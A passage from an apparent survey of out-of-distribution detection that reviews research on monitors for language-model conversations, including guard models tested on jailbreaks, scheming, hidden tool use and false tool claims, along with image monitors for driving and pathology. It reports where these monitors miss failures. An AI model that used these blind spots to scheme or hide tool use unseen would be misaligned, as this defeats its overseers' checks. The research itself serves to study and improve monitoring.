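| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
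| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

Average recall, including on the familiar unsafe conversations, rose from about 39% to 45% with the Mahalanobis distance and slightly higher with both detectors. On the seven unforeseen failures alone, recall with both detectors rose from 31.3% to 39.2%, a slightly larger gain.

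The average also hides three sets on which every monitor in the table nearly always failed. Perplexity missed deception about tools because those conversations contain few surprising tokens, whereas flattering responses contain many unusual words. A model that rated each conversation against written rules had the best result on hidden tool use, 14.7%. That method averaged only 18.2% overall, and it caught nothing at this threshold with the other five base models.

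The guard ensemble averaged 37.1% recall, slightly worse than a single guard model, because its members' scores were highly correlated. For the Mahalanobis distance, the guard model's features worked better than the pretrained model's. The combined monitor averaged 44.8% recall with the guard model's last-token vector and 39.4% with the pretrained model's. This differs from the 2023 finding, but the tasks also differ. Training a guard model may merge topics that a domain detector needs to keep apart, while preserving distinctions that matter for safety.

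### False alarms, scale and broader training

Unusual conversations are often harmless. To measure how often they would be flagged by mistake, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model flagged none of them. Adding perplexity raised the false-alarm rate to 10.9%, and adding the Mahalanobis distance raised it to 98.4%. If 2% of a service's safe conversations were in Swahili, the monitor with the Mahalanobis distance would flag about 3% of all safe conversations, three times the intended rate.

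The false-alarm rate on Swahili fell to 7.6% after the researchers added 20 of the safe Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data, and average recall stayed at 44.8%. This repair needs few examples, but a developer must first notice the problem and check that the conversations are harmless, then repeat the process for each new kind of harmless input. The Swahili set contained only safe conversations, so the test does not show whether the repaired detector would also accept unsafe ones in Swahili.

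Feng and colleagues also compared adding detectors to a small guard model with using a larger guard model, and the result depended on the model family. With Qwen2.5, adding both detectors to a guard model with 1.5 billion parameters raised average recall from 29.3% to 36.7%, slightly above the 36.0% of a guard model with 32 billion parameters. With Gemma 2, adding both detectors to the smallest guard model raised recall from 29.5% to 34.8%. Without detectors, the middle-sized Gemma guard model reached 38.8%, and one 13.5 times the size of the smallest reached 40.4%.

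Another option is to train the guard model on more kinds of failure. For each test set, Feng and colleagues trained a Gemma 2 9B guard model on the original data plus the six other sets. Average recall on the held-out failures was 51.8%, compared with 39.2% for the original guard model with both detectors. For scheming, recall was 81.6%, compared with 51.4%. Some of this gain comes from similarities between the sets, since two of them involve tools. To allow for that, Feng and colleagues compared these guard models with a group of models each trained on one extra set, counting a conversation as caught if any model in the group flagged it. Training on all six sets was clearly better for scheming and hidden tool use but worse for jailbreaks (61.2% against 68.6%). They conclude that developers shouldn't rely on diverse data alone. The figures also suggest that OOD detection is a poor substitute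 for examples of related failures when a developer can get them.

### Modelling only acceptable prompts

Ganguly and colleagues train their system, T3, without any harmful examples. It learns from about 40,000 acceptable prompts and treats a large departure from them as a possible threat. They argue that harmful prompts have to deviate from typical language to exploit a model's weaknesses. This argument relies on the idea of a typical set, the region where nearly all samples from a distribution fall.

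T3 converts each prompt into vectors with three small language models. It then draws a ball around every acceptable reference prompt, reaching to that prompt's k-th nearest neighbour in the reference set, and a ball around every test prompt, reaching to its k-th nearest neighbour among the test prompts. Four measurements describe each test prompt:

- whether it lies in any reference ball
- how many reference balls contain it
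- what share of the reference prompts lie in its own ball
- whether any reference prompt does

Finally, a statistical model fitted to these measurements from acceptable prompts produces the OOD score. Ganguly and colleagues tried two such models, a mixture of Gaussians and a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which learns a boundary around the acceptable data.

| Test set | AUROC, Gaussians | AUROC, SVM | FPR@95, Gaussians | FPR@95, SVM |
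|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 0.989 | 0.994 | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Davidson (hate speech) | 0.987 | 0.991 | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Civil Comments (toxic comments) | 0.925 | 0.968 | 20.8% | 17.2% |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 0.968 | 0.958 | 15.8% | 17.3% |
| OR-Bench (toxic prompts) | 0.911 | 0.934 | 22.2% | 25.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.759 | 0.862 | 53.6% | 45.4% |
| BeaverTails | 0.728 | 0.608 | 78.5% | 87.6% |
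| XSTest | 0.679 | 0.580 | 81.4% | 87.6% |

Ganguly and colleagues define FPR@95 as the share of safe prompts flagged when T3 catches 95% of harmful ones, but some of their figures are probably the share of harmful prompts missed when T3 accepts 95% of safe ones. The OR-Bench test used 1,500 safe prompts and 600 toxic ones. The reported 22.17% equals 133 out of 600, while no whole number out of 1,500 gives that percentage. In another test, with 250 safe prompts and 46 attacks, the reported 4.35% equals 2 out of 46. The difference matters most for OR-Bench, which Ganguly and colleagues use to argue that T3 rarely refuses harmless requests. If the 22.17% is the share of toxic prompts missed, the threshold fixes the false-alarm rate at 5%.

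The improvement over existing tools also depends on which tool and dataset are used for comparison. Ganguly and colleagues report that T3 reduced errors 37-fold on OffensEval relative to the guard model DuoGuard, which had an FPR@95 of 75.2%. The commercial Perspective API had an FPR@95 of 51.7% on the same test and 14.1% on Civil Comments, where it did slightly better than T3.

Two of the four measurements also depend on the other prompts in the test. If a thousand similar insults are tested together, each has close neighbours, so its ball is small and probably contains no acceptable prompts. The same insult among varied prompts would have a larger ball and might look more normal. When Ganguly and colleagues removed these two measurements, FPR@95 on four test sets rose from 0.1–1.6% to 21–35%. The higher range may better indicate how T3 would perform on a single prompt.

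### Whether harmful prompts are unusual by nature

In most of the T3 tests, the safe and harmful prompts came from different datasets. The safe prompts were instructions to an assistant, while those from OffensEval were social media posts. A detector could separate these by format, length or vocabulary even if none of the posts were offensive. It could also separate prompts by language. T3 had an AUROC of about 0.98 on toxic prompts in each of 14 languages, and Ganguly and colleagues take this as evidence that harmful content has a geometric signature common to all languages. But they describe T3 as trained on English, and a detector that reacts to any foreign language would also score well on this test. The Mahalanobis distance in MOOD, for example, flagged nearly all the harmless Swahili conversations.

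Results are generally weaker when both groups come from the same source. On OR-Bench the AUROC is still above 0.9, so T3 detects more than a change of dataset, although the safe and toxic prompts there come from separate subsets. On HH-RLHF, a collection of response pairs in which people marked the better one, no method did much better than chance at separating preferred responses from rejected ones. Ganguly and colleagues point out that many preferred responses contain profanity and that a pair may differ by a single word. They conclude that T3 requires a carefully chosen set of safe examples. But that requirement weakens the premise, because harmful text then stands out only against a reference set that contains nothing like it.

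T3 also detected attacks disguised as innocent study questions, with an AUROC of 0.98. This shows that such a disguise does not always make an attack look typical. However, the test used only 46 attacks, all produced by the same method, so T3 may have detected their common style.

*Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) compares toxic and non-toxic texts within individual collections. The detector uses the Mahalanobis distance on nine features that describe how a text's representation changes between the layers of a small language model. It is fitted only to non-toxic texts. To control for length, Saghir groups the texts by length and takes equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic texts from each group.

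Length explained much of the apparent success of some scores. One score separated spam from ordinary messages with an AUROC of 0.919, but this fell to 0.530 after matching for length. On jailbreaks, the same score fell from 0.836 to 0.455. The nine-feature distance still detected both with an AUROC of about 0.85 after matching, though this was measured on the data used to choose the features.

On toxic text, however, the nine-feature distance ranked the two groups the wrong way round.

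| Held-out texts, matched by length | Distance from non-toxic texts | Classifier trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.457 | 0.656 |
| Hate speech | 0.444 | 0.644 |
| Civil Comments | 0.467 | 0.555 |

The features contained some information about toxicity, since a classifier with access to labels did better than chance on the first two sets. Distance was a poor measure of toxicity because the toxic texts formed a tighter group. A group's average squared distance from a reference point is the squared distance of its centre plus its variance. Suppose the reference point is 0, non-toxic texts are centred on 0 with standard deviation 1, and toxic texts are centred on 0.5 with standard deviation 0.5. The averages are 0 + 1 = 1 for non-toxic texts and 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for toxic ones, so the toxic texts look more typical even though their centre is further away.

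These reversals are small, and the uncertainty interval for ToxicChat includes chance. Saghir used small models and a different score from T3, so T3 might still work on the same texts, but the experiment does show that a text can be toxic without being unusual. The difference in sources could therefore account for a large part of T3's best scores. Measuring how much would require running T3 on harmful and harmless texts from the same source, matched for length.

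### Wrong answers as a kind of OOD input

In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) treat a language model's vocabulary as a fixed list of labels. The last layer is a linear classifier that chooses the next token from the model's features, so detectors designed for image classifiers can be applied at each step. They compare a model that *hallucinates*, which they define as giving an incorrect response, to a classifier that has to name an unfamiliar object.

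One of their two scores measures how far the features would have to move before another token became the most likely. If z is the feature vector, and w and b are the weights and biases of the last layer, the distance between the top token a and an alternative c is

|(w_a − w_c)·z + b_a − b_c| / ‖w_a − w_c‖.

The method divides this distance by an estimate of how far z lies from the average training feature, then averages over the most likely alternatives and over all tokens in the response. A small value suggests a hallucination. The training data is unavailable or too large to process, so Liu and colleagues replace the average feature with a point where the model's prediction is as uncertain as possible. For a model without bias terms, that point is zero.

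| AUROC | Commonsense questions | School mathematics | Algebra problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, perplexity | 0.632 | 0.696 | 0.729 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, distance score | 0.692 | 0.764 | 0.762 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, perplexity | 0.619 | 0.715 | 0.717 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, distance score | 0.725 | 0.772 | 0.782 |

The score needs only one response and adds about 2% to the time per token. It beat methods that compare three responses to the same question, which work poorly when a problem has many valid solutions. Its advantage can shrink when answers are only a few tokens long.

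These figures show that a method from OOD detection can help find errors, but not that the errors come from OOD inputs. The experiments compare right and wrong answers rather than ID and OOD questions, and a model can make an arithmetic mistake on a very familiar kind of problem. The task is closer to selective prediction, where the ideal score is the chance of error rather than the likelihood ratio. Like other scores based on a model's confidence, the distance to the nearest alternatives is likely to miss an error when the model gives the wrong token a much higher probability than any other.

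### Distant topics and subtle changes

Results differ widely even with the same detector and reference set. Hofmann and colleagues compared the BBC summariser's training articles with four other kinds of text. Their method, AP-OOD, learns which tokens to emphasise instead of averaging them all. FPR@95 here is the share of OOD texts the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID texts.

| OOD texts | Mahalanobis AUROC | AP-OOD AUROC | Mahalanobis FPR@95 | AP-OOD FPR@95 |
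|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.690 | 0.975 | 92.2% | 12.9% |
| Articles from other newspapers | 0.864 | 0.985 | 64.0% | 5.8% |
| Reddit posts | 0.986 | 0.999 | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Chat messages | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The Mahalanobis distance detects nearly all chat messages but misses most articles from another news publisher. AP-OOD detects both almost equally well, with an average FPR@95 of 4.7%, compared with 27.8% for the next best method. On a translation task the improvement was much smaller, from 77.1% to 70.4%, so learning which tokens matter does not always make subtle shifts easy to detect.

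T3 shows an even wider range. Ganguly and colleagues report that nearly every detector is close to perfect when the reference set is mathematics problems and the OOD texts are about cooking or philosophy. At the other extreme, detectors do poorly on the paired responses in HH-RLHF. The hardest sets in MOOD are more like these pairs than like the cooking texts, because a conversation in which the assistant lies about a tool can be ordinary except for one sentence.

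The reference set matters as much as the OOD texts, and it is easier to define clearly for models with a narrow purpose. *Polysemantic Dropout* (Gupta, Kaur et al., 2025) tests two medical models, one for eye care and one for mental health, on questions about COVID-19 and general medicine. Its detector switches off the most active neurons in a layer, a few at a time, until the model's answer changes in meaning. The method is based on the idea that specialised models store familiar knowledge more redundantly, so more neurons should have to be switched off before answers to ID questions change. GPT-4o checks whether the meaning has changed, so each question requires many extra model runs.

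The detector converts the result into a p-value by comparing it with results from a set of ID questions held back for calibration. If two of 99 calibration questions have answers at least as fragile as the new question's answer, the p-value is (2 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.03, so the detector would flag the question at a threshold of 0.05. If new ID questions come from the same distribution as the calibration set, the detector wrongly flags at most 5% of them. One method of combining p-values from three layers preserves this bound. In the experiments, the bound held for the eye-care model but failed at some high thresholds for the mental-health model.

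The bound does not limit how many OOD questions the detector misses. Gupta and colleagues report AUROC improvements of 2% to 37% over three simpler versions of their own procedure. These figures show that the combination helps, but not how it compares with perplexity or the Mahalanobis distance. The COVID-19 questions also came with passages averaging about 6,000 tokens, and the length effect that Saghir found could make these questions easier to detect.

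A narrow reference set also makes a flag easier to act on. An eye-care assistant can decline a question about a recipe whether or not the question is harmful. A general assistant has to handle recipes, Swahili and much else, and each harmless topic added to its reference set makes an unforeseen failure more likely to resemble ordinary text and so go unflagged.

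## Tests on data from real use

Researchers chose most of the shifts in the tests so far by leaving out a class, adding noise or picking a second dataset. Data recorded on roads and in hospitals test a detector on mixtures of covariate and semantic shift, in amounts that no researcher set. For example, a car that moves from a German city to an Indian one encounters new kinds of vehicle, other road surfaces and different light all at once, and the change may be slight on one street and severe on the next.

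Tests on recorded data still differ from live use. Researchers select the images, so a test set does not show how common OOD inputs are in use, which determines how many flags are correct. Nobody acts on the flags either, whereas in live use a driver might take over or a radiologist might reread the image. All the experiments described in detail below used stored images, and published observations of live systems seem to be few. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) cites some work that comes closer to live use, including a study of a large series of real chest X-rays over time, in which monitors of the data could detect changes that did not show up in the model's overall performance.

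### Pretrained encoders as road monitors

Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, built monitors that need no access to the driving network. A frozen pretrained encoder turns each camera image into a feature vector. A density model, fitted to the training images of the street-scene collection Cityscapes, then scores how typical that vector is. They tried four encoders: CLIP, DINO, DINOv2 and Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts text prompts. They combined each with five density models:

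- average cosine similarity to all the training images
- cosine similarity to the average training feature vector
- a one-class support vector machine
- a mixture of Gaussians
- a *normalizing flow*, an invertible network g that learns to turn the training features into a standard Gaussian

The flow's density at a feature vector f is N(g(f)) × |det J(f)|, where N is the standard Gaussian density and J is the matrix of derivatives of g. The second factor corrects for how much g stretches or squeezes the space around f.

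The table gives FPR@95 for two encoders with a flow, here the share of OOD images missed.

| OOD images | Grounding DINO | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Real obstacles on the road | 16% | 37% |
| Objects added by an image generator | 2% | 43% |
| Light synthetic fog | 36% | 67% |
| Heavy synthetic fog | 0% | 21% |
| Synthetic rain | 0% | 4% |
| Real rain | 35% | 22% |
| Real snow | 4% | 3% |
| Indian roads | 0% | 0% |

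Results on synthetic rain poorly predicted results on real rain. The synthetic images show drops on the camera lens, while the real ones show only a wet scene. Grounding DINO beat CLIP on every synthetic test but missed more of the real rain, so a developer who relied on synthetic weather would have chosen the worse encoder for real rain.

The results also depended on the density model. With Grounding DINO, a mixture of Gaussians missed 58% of the generated objects, while the flow missed 2%. With CLIP, the mixture missed fewer real obstacles than the flow (23% against 37%). Broad pretraining helped most with new objects. An encoder with Grounding DINO's architecture but trained only on ImageNet missed 44% of the real obstacles.

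A difference in camera alone could explain the perfect scores on Indian roads, because those images come from a separate collection. Keser and colleagues also ran a more useful test, of whether the monitor's scores identify the images on which driving perception fails. They used three networks trained on Cityscapes for *semantic segmentation*, the task of assigning a class such as "road" or "car" to every pixel. They ranked the Indian images by the density that Grounding DINO and the flow gave them, and kept only the most typical ones. They measured performance by *mean intersection over union* (mIoU), the overlap between the predicted and true regions of a class divided by their combined area, averaged over classes.

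For a network with a ResNet-50 backbone, mIoU was 43.6% on all the images, 46.9% on the most typical half and 49.4% on the most typical quarter. For the other two networks, mIoU was four to five points higher on the most typical quarter than on all the images. The monitor's scores therefore track errors, but weakly, since the system has to discard three quarters of its images to gain about six points. At the usual threshold it would discard nearly all of them, including those the network segmented well. The experiment also lacks a comparison with the segmentation network's own confidence, which might have identified the errors better.

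### Uncertainty for each pixel

Williams, De Martini and colleagues (2024) had earlier trained the segmentation network itself to recognise its errors in a new place (*Mitigating Distributional Shift in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation from Unlabelled Data*). Their premise was that images alone can reveal both unknown classes and unfamiliar views of known ones. They used labelled images from Cityscapes and unlabelled images from the place where the vehicle would drive.

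Their method makes two versions of each unlabelled image, with different crops and colours, and segments both. If a pixel gets the same class in both versions, the method treats its label as probably right. A pixel counts as certain if its features are close enough to the average features of some class, and the method sets the distance threshold so that the share of certain pixels equals the share of consistent ones. Training then increases consistency only for the certain pixels. The network could achieve this by giving nearly every pixel the same class, but most of those labels would be wrong. To prevent this, the method adds loss terms that spread the features out and uses a different final stage for each version of the image.

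The researchers labelled more than 700 test images from London, the New Forest (a rural area of southern England) and the Scottish Highlands. The London images are the most similar to Cityscapes and the Highlands images the least. The scenes contain horses, lochs and gravel roads, none of which is a Cityscapes class. AUROC here measures how well certainty separates pixels the model classified correctly from those it got wrong, rather than ID from OOD.

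| | London | New Forest | Highlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after training on Cityscapes alone | 57% | 54% | 39% |
| AUROC, best existing method | 0.755 | 0.774 | 0.735 |
| AUROC, new method | 0.895 | 0.880 | 0.776 |
| AUROC, new method trained on London images first | – | 0.880 | 0.859 |
| AUROC, new method without images of the new place | 0.793 | 0.771 | 0.669 |

The unlabelled images account for much of the improvement. Without them, the method performed worse than the best existing one in the Highlands. Results also varied with the severity of the shift: the AUROC of methods based on disagreement between several predictions rose by 6% on average from London to the New Forest, then fell by 7% in the Highlands.

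The method had less of an advantage when Williams and colleagues replaced Cityscapes with a broader labelled set, the Berkeley DeepDrive collection. In the Highlands, an ensemble of ten networks then reached 0.866 and their own method 0.855, though the ensemble was about a tenth as fast. Their method requires someone to collect images in the new place first, so it suits shifts that a developer can anticipate. It also worked in some conditions absent from its training. After training on the Highlands, it reached 0.852 on a worldwide collection of difficult driving scenes, against 0.803 for the best existing method.

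That network was small by current standards. In *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation*, Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich (2026) added a new output stage to the encoder of SAM2, a foundation model for segmentation, and fine-tuned the network on Cityscapes. They compared its ordinary entropy with four other ways of estimating uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout and a *sub-ensemble* of ten output stages on one shared encoder average several predictions. *Test-time augmentation* averages predictions for flipped and rescaled copies of the image, and *evidential deep learning* outputs a Dirichlet distribution, as a Prior Network does.

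The OOD images were Cityscapes scenes with synthetic rain or fog, so the results show how a designed shift affects a pretrained encoder, but not how the mix of conditions in recorded weather does. The table gives the share of wrongly labelled pixels that each method marked as uncertain. Each method marked the pixels above the image's median uncertainty, about half of the total, so random marking would score about 50%.

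| Method | Clear | Rain | Fog | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 76.2% | 80.9% | 80.1% | 59 ms |
| Test-time augmentation | 81.3% | 83.9% | 77.4% | 203 ms |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 80.2% | 78.3% | 81.4% | 656 ms |
| Sub-ensemble | 91.7% | 83.2% | 89.5% | 315 ms |
| Evidential deep learning | 51.1% | 75.1% | 67.1% | 73 ms |

Despite pretraining, the network's mIoU fell from 76.6% on clear images to 46.7% in rain and 54.0% in fog. The sub-ensemble was the best at finding errors in clear weather and fog, but in rain no method improved on the ordinary network by more than three points. On a collection of indoor scenes, the ordinary network was the best of the five. The best method therefore depended on the data here too. A system that marks half of every image as uncertain would also need a much stricter threshold in use.

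### A new group of patients

In medicine, a model often meets new patients, new staining methods and new scanners together. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis*, trained classifiers to tell two subtypes of lung cancer apart on microscope slides from one collection, TCGA. They then tested them on a separate collection, CPTAC. Their system, TRUECAM, can wrap around an older image network (Inception-v3) or a foundation model for pathology such as UNI. It has three parts:

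- an output stage that keeps dissimilar inputs apart in feature space and uses this distance to detect slides outside the model's scope
- a filter that discards ambiguous regions of a slide
- *conformal prediction*, which returns a set of subtypes chosen to contain the right one at a stated rate, such as 95%

If the set contains both subtypes, the case goes to a pathologist. With Inception-v3 and a 95% target, this cut misclassified patients from 14 to fewer than four and required about 15 referrals. The foundation models made fewer errors to begin with and needed fewer referrals.

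On the new collection, the first part alone raised Inception-v3's accuracy by 7.2% over the ordinary network, and the filter raised it by another 8%. These gains came from better classification. The clearest test of OOD detection used slides without cancer that had entered the system by mistake. TRUECAM reliably caught them before the classifier could give them a cancer subtype. Conformal prediction assumes that new patients come from the same distribution as those used to calibrate it, so a hospital that calibrates on its old patients has no guarantee for a new group.

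A change of scanner can reduce the accuracy of some models and barely affect others. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* (2026) describes an experiment on 14 diagnoses, using slides stained at one hospital and scanned on three machines. Classifiers built on the foundation models CONCH-v1.5, Virchow and PRISM lost accuracy when the training and test slides came from different scanners. Those built on TITAN and UNI-v2 largely kept their accuracy. A detector that flags the new scanner would therefore be useful for the first three models but would raise mostly false alarms for the other two.

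### Judging a monitor by the errors it removes

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that researchers should judge a monitor by the wrong predictions it removes, whether or not the inputs are OOD, which makes monitoring a form of selective prediction. They call an input *out-of-model-scope* if the model gets it wrong, and they consider OOD detection a poor proxy for finding such inputs. A model can be right about an OOD input, and flagging that input discards a correct prediction. It can also be wrong about an ID input, which an ideal OOD detector would accept. The boundary of the training distribution is also ambiguous, since nobody can say how far a photograph has to be brightened before it becomes OOD, whereas a prediction is either right or wrong.

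To show that better detectors would not fully solve the problem, they simulated a perfect one by giving it the true ID and OOD labels. They tested it with two networks and 27 OOD sets, which contained new classes, altered images or adversarial attacks (images changed deliberately to cause errors). Even with new classes, it caught less than 93% of the networks' errors in the median case. With altered images and attacks, it caught fewer errors and also rejected many correct predictions.

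In one of their examples, a network classified 93.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only 55.2% after strong brightening. On 10,000 images of each kind, a perfect OOD detector would reject every brightened image, which would remove 4,480 errors and 5,520 correct predictions but leave 630 errors on the ordinary images. If only 100 of 10,000 images were brightened, it would remove about 45 of some 669 errors, or 7%. When OOD inputs are rare, most errors occur on ID inputs, and no OOD detector can remove them.

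Guérin and colleagues also found that real monitors rank differently when judged on catching errors than on catching OOD inputs. Of six monitors, one that draws boxes around the features of the training images clearly caught the most errors, but it did not stand out in the same way at catching OOD inputs. The tests used small image sets, so they show that the two rankings can differ, but not how much they differ on roads or in clinics.

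Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, applied the error criterion to a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The images were synthetic. One monitor checks that the aircraft's position and angle are within the planned range, another checks simple image statistics such as brightness, and a third compares the network's features with those of its correct detections. All figures are shares of the 2,212 test images.

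| Monitor | Errors removed | Errors remaining | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Position and angle | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Image statistics (OOD) | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Network features (errors) | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

The monitor designed to catch errors removed as many of them as the OOD monitor did and rejected fewer than half as many correct outputs. But when the researchers added mild noise, the error rate rose to 31.9%, and the error monitor removed only 3.9 percentage points of this, perhaps because the noise also disturbed the features it relies on. The OOD monitor removed all the errors, but only by rejecting practically every image. An OOD monitor can therefore be useful even when monitors are judged by the errors they catch, because it can protect against shifts that disable an error monitor.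 Dario and colleagues consider the number of false alarms still too high for safety-critical use.

### When nobody knows which predictions were wrong

The main objection to Guérin and colleagues is that the error criterion requires correct answers, which are often unavailable in real use. Guérin and colleagues say errors are easy to count because researchers have labelled datasets. A hospital with a new scanner may learn the right diagnosis weeks later, or only for the patients it sends for a biopsy. Dario and colleagues call a model's scope "purely theoretical" for this reason.

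The reply limits where developers can apply the criterion, but it does not make OOD detection a good substitute. Before release, developers can compare monitors on labelled recordings. After release, they need a signal that doesn't require labels, such as the consistency between two versions of an image in the segmentation experiment, and they need to know whether that signal correlates with errors.

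Badea and colleagues tested several such signals on two chest X-ray classifiers. Their monitors compare a batch of new images with a reference batch and raise an alarm if the two differ. In one test, the researchers changed the classifier's features without changing its predictions. The logits are Wh + b, where h is the feature vector, W the weights and b the biases of the last layer. If a change δ satisfies Wδ = 0, then

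W(h + δ) + b = Wh + b,

so every prediction stays the same. A monitor of the features raised an alarm in all six such tests, and a monitor of the logits in none.

They also altered the X-rays themselves in 30 ways, such as blurring or darkening them. The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the logit monitor in 52%. They measured harm by the *Brier score*, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. The change in the average predicted probability best predicted how much this score worsened. Neither feature signal predicted it better than assuming the average harm every time, but a feature signal ranked best when harm was measured as a loss of AUROC. The alterations were simulated and both classifiers were weak on these X-rays, so the ranking may not hold in a clinic. The test with unchanged predictions does not depend on how good the classifiers are, and it proves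 that a feature alarm can be statistically correct when no prediction has changed. A hospital that receives a feature alarm therefore still has to label some of the new images to find out whether the model has become less accurate.

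## Telling a new kind of input from a rare one

A rare input comes from a part of the reference distribution with few examples. A novel input comes from another source. In a collection of cat photographs, a hairless cat that appears once in ten thousand images is rare and an airplane is novel, but a detector can give both a high OOD score. Inputs with an unclear label, such as a blurred pet, can also score high even when they are common.

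The two cases call for different responses. A developer should keep the hairless cat, label it and train on it, because the classifier is supposed to recognise it. For the airplane, the system should withhold its answer and someone should find out where the picture came from. *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Udayangani, Dolatabadi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of automated skin cancer detection, which has to separate rare but known kinds of lesion from unknown ones. Rejecting a rare known lesion means missing a diagnosis the system could have made, while accepting an unknown one gives the patient a wrong diagnosis.

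Data collection can turn a rare input into a novel one. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek et al., 2025) describes a collector of handwriting samples who discards illegible characters. An illegible character is then new relative to the dataset, though it is only uncommon in real handwriting.

### Two bell curves

The earlier example from Li and colleagues illustrates the difference numerically. ID inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD inputs follow one centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1, so the OOD-to-ID likelihood ratio at x is e^(2x−2).

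| x | ID density | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.004 | 0.0003 |
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 55 |

An input at −3 is rare but almost certainly not novel, because the OOD source produces such values even less often than the ID source does. An input at 2 has twelve times the ID density of one at −3, but its density is higher under the OOD source than under the ID source. The points −3 and 3 have the same ID density, so no score based on that density alone can separate them, although their ratios of OOD to ID density differ by a factor of about 160,000.

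Suppose a detector flags low ID density. An OOD value a then outranks an ID value b when a is further from 0, which happens when a − b and a + b have the same sign. These are independent normal variables, each with mean 2 and variance 2. If Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution, the AUROC is

Φ(√2)² + (1 − Φ(√2))² = 0.921² + 0.079² = 0.855.

For the likelihood ratio, the AUROC is the probability that a exceeds b, or Φ(√2) = 0.921.

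When both detectors accept 95% of ID inputs, the density detector flags inputs below −1.96 or above 1.96 and catches 52% of OOD inputs. The ratio detector flags inputs above 1.64 and catches 64%. Half of the density detector's false alarms are below −1.96, where fewer than one in 20,000 OOD inputs fall.

A high ratio does not prove that an input is novel. If 1% of inputs are OOD, an input at x = 2 has only about a 7% chance of being OOD, and the chance exceeds 50% only above x = 3.3.

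### Why unfamiliar images can have a high likelihood

A developer without OOD examples might train a generative model on ID images and flag new images with a low likelihood, but this can fail badly. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) recounts a 2019 finding by Nalisnick and colleagues that a model trained on CIFAR-10 gave images of house numbers a higher likelihood than its own training images. In a later test with Glow, a normalizing flow, likelihood had an AUROC of 0.064, which means the house number had a higher likelihood than the ID image in about 94% of pairs.

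Even a perfect model of the ID distribution can assign higher density to OOD inputs. Suppose an image has 3,072 independent pixel values, as many as a CIFAR-10 image. ID values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD values have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, as in lower-contrast pictures. The log density under the ID distribution is a constant minus half the sum of the squared values. That sum is about 3,072 for an ID image and 768 for an OOD image, so the OOD image's log density is higher by about 1,152 nats. The log likelihood ratio of OOD to ID still separates them easily, at about −2,480 for the ID image and +980 for the OOD image.

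In-distribution images fall in the typical set rather than near the point of highest density, because there is so little space around that point. For a sequence of L symbols from a source with an entropy of H bits per symbol, the typical set contains the sequences whose probability lies between 2^(−L(H+ε)) and 2^(−L(H−ε)), where ε is a small tolerance. Take 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The most probable single sequence is 100 heads, with a probability of 0.00003, but it is not in the typical set. Any particular sequence with 90 heads is billions of times less probable, but there are 17 trillion of them, and their combined probability is 13%.

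A *typicality test* therefore flags an input if its likelihood is much lower or much higher than usual for ID inputs. In the pixel example, the sum of squares for ID images has a standard deviation of 78, so the test flags an OOD image with a sum of 768, which is 29 standard deviations below the average. But the test does not distinguish rare inputs from novel ones. In the example with two bell curves, it gives the same result for −3 and 3 because their densities are equal.

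Li and colleagues also object that typicality depends on which property of the input the developer measures. An image with all pixel values equal to 0 has a typical average but an atypical sum of squares. If the values are all 1, the sum of squares is typical, at 3,072, but the average is 55 standard deviations too high. The same choice of property arises with text, where *Trust The Typical* measures typicality in the features of particular language models.

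Another remedy is to divide the likelihood by that of a second model. Kim and colleagues describe a 2019 method by Ren and colleagues that compares a model of the meaningful content with a model of the background. Other researchers have combined the likelihood with a measure of how well a general-purpose compressor such as PNG compresses the image, because simple images tend to have a high likelihood whatever they show. For example, a house number might have a log likelihood of −5,000 under the ID model and −4,800 under a general one, while a cat has −7,000 and −7,500. The house number has the higher likelihood under the ID model, but subtracting the general model's log likelihood gives −200 for the house number and +500 for the cat, so the comparison correctly identifies the house number as OOD.

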